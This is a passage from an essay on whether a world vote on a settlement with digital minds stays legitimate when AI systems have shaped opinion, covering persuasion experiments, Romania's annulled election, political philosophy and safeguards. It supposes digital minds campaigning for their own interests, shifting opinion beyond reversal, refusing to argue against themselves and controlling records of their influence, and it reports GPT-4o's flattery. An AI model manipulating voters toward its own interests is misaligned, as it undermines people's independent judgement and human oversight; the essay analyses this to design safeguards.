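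Small biases of this kind could grow as people read one another's posts. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models a social network where many users let an AI system rewrite their posts. The AI makes each post a little more favourable to, say, abortion rights than its writer is. Friends who read the post adjust their own views slightly, and the AI then tilts their posts too. When 60% of users relied on the AI, the long-run shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the shift from a single round of rewriting. The effect was strongest when people were easily swayed and opinion was almost evenly split. These figures come from a simulation, and real people might notice the tilt, argue with it or stop using the tool.

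This route would be the hardest to defend against because it could happen without anyone planning it. Companies could build assistants that speak warmly of AI systems simply because users prefer such assistants, and a generation might grow up asking them what a fair settlement would be.

### When public opinion becomes a choice

Cheap persuasion may also change what powerful groups want from the public. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) presents a mathematical model of this, in which a ruling elite needs half the public's support for a policy and can pay to shift opinion. The cost rises faster than the size of the shift, so changing most people's minds costs disproportionately more than changing a few. The elite's preference between two policies depends on circumstances, which may be different next year.

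An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose getting its way is worth 1 to the elite each year, moving opinion by 20 points also costs 1, and moving it half as far costs a quarter as much. The elite currently wants a policy that 70% of people support. If it does nothing now and wants the opposite policy next year, lowering support to 50% would cost as much as the elite would gain. If it is equally likely to want either policy next year, it does better to spend 0.11 now to lower support to about 63%, which cuts the cost of a later reversal from 1 to 0.44. The elite therefore benefits from weakening support for its own policy, because a more evenly divided public costs less to sway.

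Suppose the cost of persuasion falls by three quarters. An elite that starts with 95% support, and would previously have left opinion alone, now benefits from lowering support to 80%. Kunievsky calls this tendency to move society towards an even split the "polarization pull".

If two elites with opposite aims take turns in power, each wants to leave opinion where the other can't afford to move it back. Kunievsky calls such positions "semi-locks". In the example, support above 70% would be safe from a rival making its last move at the old cost of persuasion, but support would have to exceed 90% at the new cost. Competition could therefore push people's opinions apart or together, depending on the costs and on where opinion starts.

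Digital minds that always wanted the same settlement would not need to keep the public divided as insurance against a change in their own preferences. To win a single vote, they would only have to raise support just past the threshold. If voters could reopen the terms every twenty years, the digital minds would benefit from shifting opinion so far that human campaigners could not reverse it.

The model's weak point is its assumption that public opinion stays where the elite moves it. In the experiments, most of the shift disappeared within a year, so an elite would have to keep persuading people. The assumption might still hold for people who talked to the same persuasive assistant every day, but no experiment has tested this for long.

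### Opinions about AI systems themselves

There seem to be no published experiments in which a chatbot argues for AI rights or against regulating AI. This is a large gap, because such experiments would come closest to a settlement campaign and results from other topics may not carry over. Unlike a chatbot arguing about taxes, one arguing for AI interests would have a stake in the outcome, and people might trust it less for that reason or feel sorry for it.

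There is some evidence that people would trust a chatbot less if they knew it was biased or trying to persuade them. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an American survey experiment in which people chatted with ChatGPT about economic policy after reading different information about its possible bias. The chatbot was less persuasive when it seemed politically biased. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a British experiment covering 60 policy issues. Telling people the chatbot's aim and instructions beforehand reduced its persuasive effect by at least two points on every issue, whereas a label that only identified its messages as AI-generated had little effect.

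The campaign to save GPT-4o suggests that users' sympathy for an AI system can also be strong. When OpenAI replaced the model in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a friend or confidant, and within about a day the company restored it for paying customers. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, after more protests and a petition that about 20,000 people signed. By then, the company said, only 0.1% of users chose it each day, although that was hundreds of thousands of people.

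Nobody had instructed GPT-4o to campaign for itself, and the protesters were a tiny, self-selected part of the public. Still, their attachment was partly a product of training. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update to the model because it flattered people too much, which the company attributed to giving too much weight to users' short-term feedback. OpenAI had unintentionally created a small lobby for one of its products. A digital mind that wanted allies could presumably win more supporters.

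In a 2024 study of 300 Americans, the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming found that two-thirds thought ChatGPT might have at least some conscious experience, and that more frequent users were more likely to think so. Using chatbots may lead people to see minds in them, but people already inclined to do so may also enjoy talking to chatbots more.

### Why a real campaign might achieve less

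Most of these experiments paid people for their attention, and few voters would choose to spend 15 minutes arguing with a chatbot about policy. According to Nature Asia (2025), the participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which makes it hard to say what would happen in an ordinary campaign.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter by chatbot costs between $48 and $74, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaigning. The saving is modest, and ordinary campaigns were much easier to expand. But hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, and a digital mind that already managed someone's calendar would not have to pay to reach her.

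In the experiments, participants usually heard from only one persuader, but a world vote would have campaigns on both sides, and the effects of two equally good chatbots might cancel out. That depends on whether opponents of a settlement could get a chatbot as good as the one its supporters used. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the strongest models could influence a contest by deciding which positions the models will argue for. If the strongest persuaders were themselves digital minds, they might decline to argue against their own interests.

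An average shift of two points on an opinion scale could also change many votes or hardly any, because a vote changes only when someone crosses the midpoint. Someone who moves from 20 to 35 still votes no, but a move from 49 to 51 changes their vote. The shift would matter most if public support was close to the threshold for winning the vote, and campaigners can see from the polls when that is.

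### Romania's annulled election

It is harder to prove afterwards what effect an influence campaign had than to measure influence in an experiment. Romania faced this problem after the first round of its presidential election on 24 November 2024. The far-right independent Călin Georgescu came first with 23% of the vote, although most polls had put him below 10%. He had declared no campaign spending, and his videos had spread rapidly on TikTok. On 4 December the government released intelligence documents that described hidden payments to influencers and about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active two weeks before the vote. The documents also pointed to similarities with Russian operations elsewhere. Two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the first round, which it had confirmed earlier the same week.

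The documents described a campaign but did not estimate how many votes it had won. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate, so the campaign would have had to supply about one in six of his 2.1 million votes to put him in the runoff. It may have done so, but there was no comparable election without the TikTok accounts to measure its effect against. The investigative site Snoop then reported that a mainstream governing party had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that helped him.

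Romania reran the election in May 2025 and barred Georgescu from running. George Simion, a nationalist who had backed him, won 41% in the first round and lost the runoff. His result suggests that many Romanians wanted such a candidate anyway, although anger at the annulment probably won him some votes. The Council of Europe's Venice Commission advised in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections on classified intelligence alone.

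Evidence of influence on voters might be weaker after a world vote than it was in Romania, which could compare the first round with earlier polls and investigate who had paid. If AI assistants had influenced voters gradually over ten years, there might be no sudden jump in support and no payment to trace, and the best records of the conversations could belong to the digital minds or to the companies that ran them.

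### The experiment that would help most

The most useful experiment would last at least six months, concern AI itself, and end in a vote with consequences. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to three groups and give them free AI assistants for everyday use. The first group's assistant would never raise the subject of AI rights. The second group's would occasionally raise it and favour stronger legal protection for AI systems. The third group would have two assistants that disagreed about AI rights. Researchers would tell all the volunteers beforehand that their assistant might try to influence them, but not on which subject.

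At the end, everyone would vote by secret ballot on how to spend a real sum, for example whether £1 million should go to research on AI welfare or to a children's hospital. Counting each group's ballots separately would show the effect without revealing anyone's vote, and a second ballot six months later would show how much of the effect had lasted. Detecting a two-point difference in a close vote would require about 10,000 people in each group, or 30,000 in total. That is fewer than half as many as took part in the 2025 experiments, though keeping them in the study for a year would cost much more.

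If the one-sided assistant moved the vote by ten points and most of that shift lasted six months, daily contact would be far more powerful than the single conversations researchers have studied so far. If the group with two assistants voted like the group with a neutral one, the best protection for voters might be access to a good assistant arguing the other side. If all three groups voted alike, the large effects in paid surveys would probably be a poor guide to how people vote after living with these systems.

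## Whether a vote is valid when one party has shaped opinion

Even if everyone accepted a measurement of how far digital minds had moved public opinion before a world vote, people would still disagree about whether the vote was valid. Some would say it was, because voters may change their minds for any reason they like. Others would say that, by influencing voters, the digital minds had partly accepted their own offer.

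### Williams's test

The best-known principle behind the second reaction comes from the English philosopher Bernard Williams. In *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, Williams (2005) starts from the axiom that power does not justify itself. If a state tells people they would be wrong to resist it, it claims to be more than an occupying army, so it owes each of them a justification. If they accept the justification, that normally counts in the state's favour. But a state can also drill people into accepting it, so Williams adds what he calls the critical theory principle, which says that acceptance doesn't count if it was produced by the coercive power that needs justifying.

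If a royal family runs every school in its country, and the schools teach that the family is sacred, the pupils' belief doesn't improve the family's claim to rule. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, reads this principle as a ban on circular reasoning. The pupils trust the family because of what their teachers tell them, and the teachers get their authority only from the family. Compulsory schools also teach arithmetic, but pupils can check it for themselves.

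Voters on a settlement could face similar circular reasoning. Their AI assistants might tell them that the treaty bots are safe, while the engineers who vouch for the assistants rely on other AI systems to inspect them.

The principle doesn't apply well to a first vote, though, because it concerns coercive power. A chatbot that argues well isn't coercing anyone, and the treaty bots would not yet exist. The principle would apply much better to a later vote, once digital minds ran the power stations and enforced the terms. It also applies to the digital minds' own consent, since developers can delete them and choose their preferences.

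As Aytac points out, Williams had argued more broadly in an earlier book that someone who learns she accepts a moral claim only because of somebody else's power has no reason to go on accepting it. That version would cover persuasion before a first vote, if persuasiveness is a kind of power. Aytac warns against stretching the principle so far, because power can produce acceptance without dominating the people who accept. His example is citizens who support their state because its use of force against outsiders flatters their sense of who they are. Voters might similarly favour digital minds that had humbled a rival country, which would be a poor reason but would not involve coercion.

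Williams thought the principle sound and saw that the difficulty lay in deciding what counts as "produced by" power.

### Every electorate is shaped by someone

The economist Joseph Schumpeter argues in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (2006, first published in 1942) that politicians and interest groups can largely create the will of the people. What elections reveal, he writes, is mostly "not a genuine but a manufactured will". He compares political campaigns with advertising, but notes that advertising can't keep selling a bad cigarette, because smokers find out what it is like. Voters often can't easily try out a decision before they make it, and a permanent settlement would be an extreme case.

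This argument seems to rule out too much. Somebody has shaped every electorate, so if shaped opinion makes consent invalid, no vote has ever been valid. A vote against a settlement would have the same problem as a vote for one, since a century of films about murderous robots has shaped opinion too. Schumpeter himself admits that a genuine will is hard to distinguish from a manufactured one, because people's genuine wants also come from past influences, including propaganda.

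Ingham (2016), in *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy*, suggests an answer by distinguishing control over a decision from control over its effects. He imagines an autocrat who asks an adviser how a policy will affect unemployment, and the adviser can convince him of anything on this subject. The autocrat still controls whether the policy goes ahead, because that depends on what he wants, but he has lost control over unemployment. In the same way, someone who takes bad advice from a self-serving financial adviser still controls her investments, but no longer controls when she can retire.

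Ingham then supposes that the adviser can make the autocrat want any policy. In that case, the adviser rules through the autocrat. So for the people to rule, policy must follow their will, and no single person or group may control that will. Influence short of control is compatible with popular rule. Ingham thinks real competition usually stops any one group from getting control, since its rivals are trying to persuade the same voters.

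Persuasion shapes every vote, but an ordinary electorate hears from many persuaders who want different things, and none of them could obtain whatever result it liked. In a vote on a settlement with digital minds, one side might be able to. Competition among AI companies would not be enough to prevent this, because rival systems could disagree about other matters, such as taxes, and still all favour the settlement.

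### Where to draw the line

Ingham's standard concerns what a persuader could do, but an election court would also need to judge what the persuader had done, and could use several criteria to do so.

Deception is the easiest ground for invalidating a vote to defend, because people can usually escape a contract they signed because of a lie. It would cover a campaign that invented test results for the treaty bots, but not one that truthfully told voters that 0.01% of all resources would make them rich and never mentioned that the share could not grow. Schumpeter called such selective information "an attempt to lie by speaking the truth". But every campaign selects its facts, so banning selection would mean banning campaigns. A more workable rule might require each side to publish answers to the other side's hardest questions.

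Flattery, fake crowds, or an AI companion that turns cold when its user disagrees can influence people by bypassing their judgement. It is harder to tell whether arguments that look rational do the same. In the persuasion experiments, the number of claims mattered more than the number of true ones, so some people may have been persuaded by sheer volume. Researchers could check by giving a randomly chosen group of volunteers a version of the campaign's case with serious errors planted in it, and correcting the errors afterwards. If the faulty version persuaded as many people as the original, the quality of the argument was not what persuaded them.

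Rules about unequal means can be applied without working out how each voter formed an opinion. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that freedom of speech may need adjusting for AIs with superhuman abilities, much as campaign finance laws can restrict the speech of billionaires. It isn't obvious what such rules should equalize, since an AI could overwhelm a human debater by writing far faster even if both campaigns had the same budget. Equal means would also show only that the contest was fair, because two equally matched campaigns can both mislead people.

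A stake in the result is a weaker ground for objection. Employers and trade unions both have a stake in labour law, and they often know more about it than anyone else. Some human opponents of a settlement, such as companies that would lose unpaid digital workers, would have a stake too. A stake is a good reason to check what somebody says, and it becomes a serious objection when voters have no other source to check those claims against.

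Williams's earlier book suggested asking instead whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they had come to hold it. Good teaching passes this test, because most adults are glad someone made them learn to read. A voter who discovered that her twelve online friends were all the same AI system would probably feel differently about the opinions she had picked up from them.

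Williams recognized a weakness in this criterion. Someone whose outlook has changed completely will approve of whatever changed it, so a woman whose AI assistant had spent ten years making her fond of AI systems might be grateful for it. Williams's answer was to imagine people questioning their beliefs step by step, asking at each stage whether they had any independent reason to trust the source. It helps if they hear about the influence early, and in experiments disclosure weakened chatbots' persuasive effect. But Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on AI and public debate, that a manipulative system could be completely open about how it works and still do damage.

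Even so, this is probably the best criterion, because it leaves the judgement to the voters and organizers could apply it. A month before the vote, they could give each person a plain record of how AI systems had tried to influence her. If many people then changed their answer, the earlier opinion was a poor basis for consent. The problem is that the digital minds, or the companies that run them, would hold the records.

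### A better arguer who is honest

Suppose the digital minds told no lies, used no fake accounts and disclosed their aims, and still won because they argued far better than anyone else. This does not seem to be a defect in the vote. People who change their minds for good reasons are doing what voters should do, and throwing out their votes would punish them for learning something. Similarly, we do not usually think a patient's consent is weaker because her doctor explained the operation brilliantly.

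An example with invented numbers shows a remaining problem. A voter starts out thinking that a settlement is as likely to be good for humans as bad. A human advocate could make a convincing case for 80% of good settlements and 20% of bad ones, so if she hears a convincing case from him, she should think the settlement is 80% likely to be good. A much better advocate could make a convincing case for 99% of good settlements and 95% of bad ones. A convincing case from this advocate should raise her estimate only to 51%, because she would probably have heard one even if the settlement were bad. If she is as convinced as she would be by the human advocate, she is making a mistake.

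An advocate's influence on a voter is not a problem if she can be sure that the advocate is honest. If she knows it argues only for settlements that are good for humans, its support for a settlement is strong evidence that the settlement is good. Bostrom and Shulman expect this honesty to be difficult for humans to verify, particularly in AIs capable of sophisticated strategic thinking. They add that even if the experts who built a system could verify its honesty, the wider public might not believe them.

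Honesty also limits what a persuader can do. By Ingham's standard, the adviser rules the autocrat only if he could make the autocrat want anything. An adviser who could never argue for what he thought false would have much less power, however eloquent he was. So honest argument from digital minds would weaken consent very little if they were unable to deceive, but more if they merely chose to be honest this time, because then they could have won with a bad case too.

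Voters could hear from an equally capable system arguing against the settlement, if they could find one that would try its hardest to win. That would be a less crude remedy than silencing the more persuasive side. Courts let a skilled prosecutor speak, but many of them give a poor defendant a lawyer.

### A settlement that passes 54 to 46

Suppose the world votes on the example settlement, and 54% of voters say yes. Researchers find that the digital minds' campaign moved 5% of voters from no to yes. Without the campaign, only 49% would have voted yes, and the settlement would have failed.

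Whether one party's influence invalidates a vote depends on which kinds of influence count against it. For example, false claims might have moved 2% of voters, fake crowds 1%, and accurate arguments another 2%.

| Influence that a court disregards | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 46% |
| False claims | 52% | 48% |
| False claims and fake crowds | 51% | 49% |
| All of it, including accurate arguments | 49% | 51% |

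A court would uphold the result if it objected only to lies and trickery, but would overturn it if it objected to every change in opinion the digital minds had caused. So in this case the future of the galaxies depends on whether honest argument by the digital minds can invalidate the vote.

The outcome also depends on the remedy. If the court threw out the votes of the 5%, yes would still win by 49 to 46. To overturn the result, it would have to count those votes as no, which is how these people would have voted if nobody had persuaded them. Many of them would be furious, since they had sincerely changed their minds.

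No court would know the numbers this precisely. Ballots are secret, so the 5% would have to come from an experiment, perhaps one comparing voters with a group the campaign had not reached. If the estimate could be wrong by two points either way, the result without the campaign would have been between 47% and 51% in favour. The settlement would probably have failed, but nobody could be sure.

It also matters whether the digital minds could have moved opinion 5 points the other way. If they could, the settlement would have passed with 54% when they wanted it and failed with 44% when they didn't, so the choice was really theirs. If 60% of people had favoured the settlement beforehand, the same campaign could not have changed the outcome.

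Requiring a two-thirds majority would make the vote much harder to sway. If all 5.9 billion adults voted and support started at 49%, the digital minds would have to win over a little over 59 million people to reach a simple majority, but more than a billion, about 18 times as many, to reach two-thirds. If the effort required rose with the square of the shift, it would be about 300 times as great.

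But a result of 67% would not show that people had decided independently. The campaign might have moved only 5% of voters, with 62% already in agreement, or it might have moved 18%, with 49% already in agreement. The larger shift is conceivable. In the contest between AI and human persuaders, 48% of the people who began opposed to a position supported it after one conversation with an AI. If the same share of opponents changed their minds here, support would rise from 49% to about 73%. This is an extreme case, since most of that effect wore off within a year, but it shows that a high threshold alone cannot rule out a result produced by the campaign.

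A vote threshold can guarantee that a majority would have approved without outside influence only if people know the largest share of voters that influence could sway. If no campaign could sway more than 5% of voters, any result above 55% would be enough. If the limit were one voter in six, the result would have to be above two-thirds. Nobody can state such a limit for systems that don't exist yet.

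A high threshold also helps anyone who wants to stop a settlement. If 70% of people would accept it, opponents could block it by persuading fewer than 4% of voters to switch to no. Some of those opponents might be digital minds that expected better terms later.

### Safeguards and who would run them

Several safeguards could reduce influence or repair its effects. Each one gives somebody a new power over the vote.

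| Safeguard | What it repairs | Who must run it |
|---|---|---|
| Voting before strong persuasion exists | Most of the influence | Governments willing to hold a world vote early |
| Limits on persuasive systems | Unequal means, bypassing of judgement | Regulators able to inspect private systems |
| AI guardians | False claims, sheer volume | Developers, and whoever checks them |
| Secluded citizens' assemblies | Pressure during the campaign | Organizers who choose members and witnesses |
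| AI-mediated deliberation | Poor discussion among large numbers of people | Whoever controls the model |
| Repeated votes | Short-lived changes of opinion | A body able to delay the settlement |

Limits on persuasive systems are the most direct safeguard. Bostrom and Shulman suggest restricting extreme persuasion until people have more precise defences, and requiring people to use special interfaces to talk to such systems. An interface could limit an AI's replies to human speed and length, which removed its advantage over coached debaters in the experiments. But this would also slow down accurate information. It would be hard to enforce, since a model small enough for a laptop can be highly persuasive, and regulators might have to monitor private conversations. Someone would also have to decide when answering a question becomes campaigning.

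An AI guardian would work for the voter, checking other systems' claims and pointing out omissions. It could handle more claims than any human fact-checker. But the guardian could become the adviser in Ingham's example. If people accept whatever it tells them, its makers have more power over the vote than either campaign. Bostrom and Shulman think people without technical skills could still reach agreement if each trusted some authority able to verify an AI system, and the systems then agreed with one another. That would work only if the systems were independent. Organizers could at least test guardians by giving them arguments with known flaws and publishing how many they caught.

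A citizens' assembly is a group of people, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence and make recommendations. Assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, according to Enríquez and colleagues. If the members met for some months without outside contact, they would escape the last and most intense part of the campaign. They would still bring their old opinions, including any that an AI assistant had encouraged for years.

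Size is a bigger limitation in a close vote. In a world assembly of 200, each member would represent almost 30 million adults. If 49% of the public favoured the settlement, a random group of 200 would have a majority in favour just over a third of the time. Persuading or bribing 101 people is also far easier than persuading three billion. An assembly would be more useful for improving the terms and writing the information that voters receive.

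A larger secluded group could help measure influence. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes deliberative polls, which question a representative sample of people before and after they study and discuss an issue. The result is an estimate of what the public would think if it did the same. If a few thousand people deliberated in seclusion and 45% then favoured the settlement, while 54% of the public voted for it, the campaign would deserve a close look. The gap would not prove manipulation, since the organizers' choice of witnesses could have caused it.

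AI systems might let millions of people deliberate. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024. Members of a small group write down their opinions, and the system drafts statements that they might all endorse. It predicts how each person would rate each draft, presents the most promising one, and revises it after the members criticize it. In British trials, people preferred its statements to a human mediator's more than half the time.

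Revel and Pénigaud welcome such tools as a way for people to discover what they share, but they think it dangerous to let the outputs decide anything. What people say they want depends partly on how they are asked, and there is no single collective will for a machine to find. Designers have to choose what makes a statement representative, and most users never see those choices. One method, for example, favours statements that appeal to people who otherwise disagree, which is sensible but does not measure majority opinion.

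Enríquez and colleagues are more enthusiastic, but they too would keep language models at a distance from formal decisions. They would use AI to translate, summarize, keep discussions civil and prompt people to reflect. They acknowledge that models tend to flatter users and that AI summaries can underrepresent minority views. A settlement would add another danger, because a system that can predict which statement each person will accept has the information a persuader needs. Such a system should not belong to either party.

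The settlement could be required to pass two votes a year apart, so that the effects of persuasion have time to fade. The AI's effect in the persuasion contest shrank by about 85% in five to ten months. If the campaign's 5 points shrank as much, support would fall to just under 50% and the second vote would fail. This works only if the campaign stops after the first vote, and it would be hard to stop a daily assistant from being persuasive. Repeating the vote also takes time, which matters if humans are losing bargaining power.

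The interval would be more useful if people could spend it living under part of the settlement, perhaps through a short agreement with a sunset clause. Like Schumpeter's smokers, they would then have some experience to weigh against what the campaigns told them. A trial could show whether digital minds kept their word about small things, but not what it is like to have given up the galaxies.

### Voting early or late

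The simplest protection is to hold the vote before digital minds become very persuasive. An early vote would reflect the conclusions people reached by arguing among themselves, with whatever help existing AI systems gave them. It may already be late for this, since current systems out-argue elite debaters in written debates.

An early vote would also be badly informed. People would be deciding before anyone knew whether digital minds had interests, whether treaty bots worked, or how many digital minds there would be. They might promise too much to systems that felt nothing, or too little to systems that suffered. In twenty years they could know far more, but digital minds would have discovered much of it and would probably be explaining it to them. Waiting would therefore improve voters' information but also give the other party more control over it.

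One compromise is to vote early on the procedure and later on the terms. The early vote could settle who will vote, what majority they need, which persuasive techniques are banned and who keeps the records. People already know enough to judge these matters. They can decide that fake accounts should be illegal, for example, without understanding digital minds in detail.

Human voters could also write down early what would change their minds. Bostrom and Shulman propose a similar check for digital minds, in which earlier saved copies of a mind could approve or veto later changes to it after seeing their effects. A voter might write that she would accept a permanent settlement if independent engineers had tested the treaty bots for ten years without a failure. If she later voted yes after such tests, she would have good reason to think she had learned something. If she voted yes without them,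 she would at least know to ask herself why.

Early records should not bind anyone. A voter may discover that she was wrong about what mattered, and holding her to her old conditions would put them above her current judgment only because they came first.

### Who may write the rules

Somebody has to design and run each of these safeguards, and people could challenge that person's authority too. If a commission picks the AI guardians, for example, voters will ask who picked the commission. If it was chosen by an earlier vote, the digital minds may have influenced that vote as well, and safeguarding it would require another commission.

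Agreeing early on rules about persuasion can ease this problem. Bostrom and Shulman observe that people on opposite sides of a dispute, each confident of being right, have reason to support a reliable way of finding the truth, as long as nobody yet knows whose views it will confirm. Supporters and opponents of a settlement could agree on such rules for the same reason. Agreement will be harder once polls show who is winning, because the side that is ahead will see any new restriction as an attempt to take away its lead.

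Digital minds would also have to accept the rules for the result to bind them. They could fairly demand limits on how developers shape their preferences before they vote, and a developer that refused would have a weak case for complaining about propaganda.

Spreading the safeguards among bodies that don't answer to one another would help. One country's courts could hold the records while another's universities ran the deliberative poll, with guardians from several rival developers. Any of them might be biased or corrupt, but a persuader would have to capture most of them to go undetected. This protects better against a dishonest official than against a belief that everybody shares. If AI systems had spent thirty years teaching people that settlements are harmless, the judges, professors and developers would have learned it too.

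Williams treats the legitimacy of a state as a matter of degree and regards a sharp division between legitimate and illegitimate states as artificial. He doesn't require each rule to come from a body that is itself above suspicion, a standard no chain of authorization could meet. Votes can also be more or less legitimate, and how legitimate a vote needs to be depends on what it decides. A result of 54 to 46 with some doubtful influence behind it might be good enough for a five-year agreement that the next vote could end, but it would be a very poor reason to hold people to the same terms in 2500.
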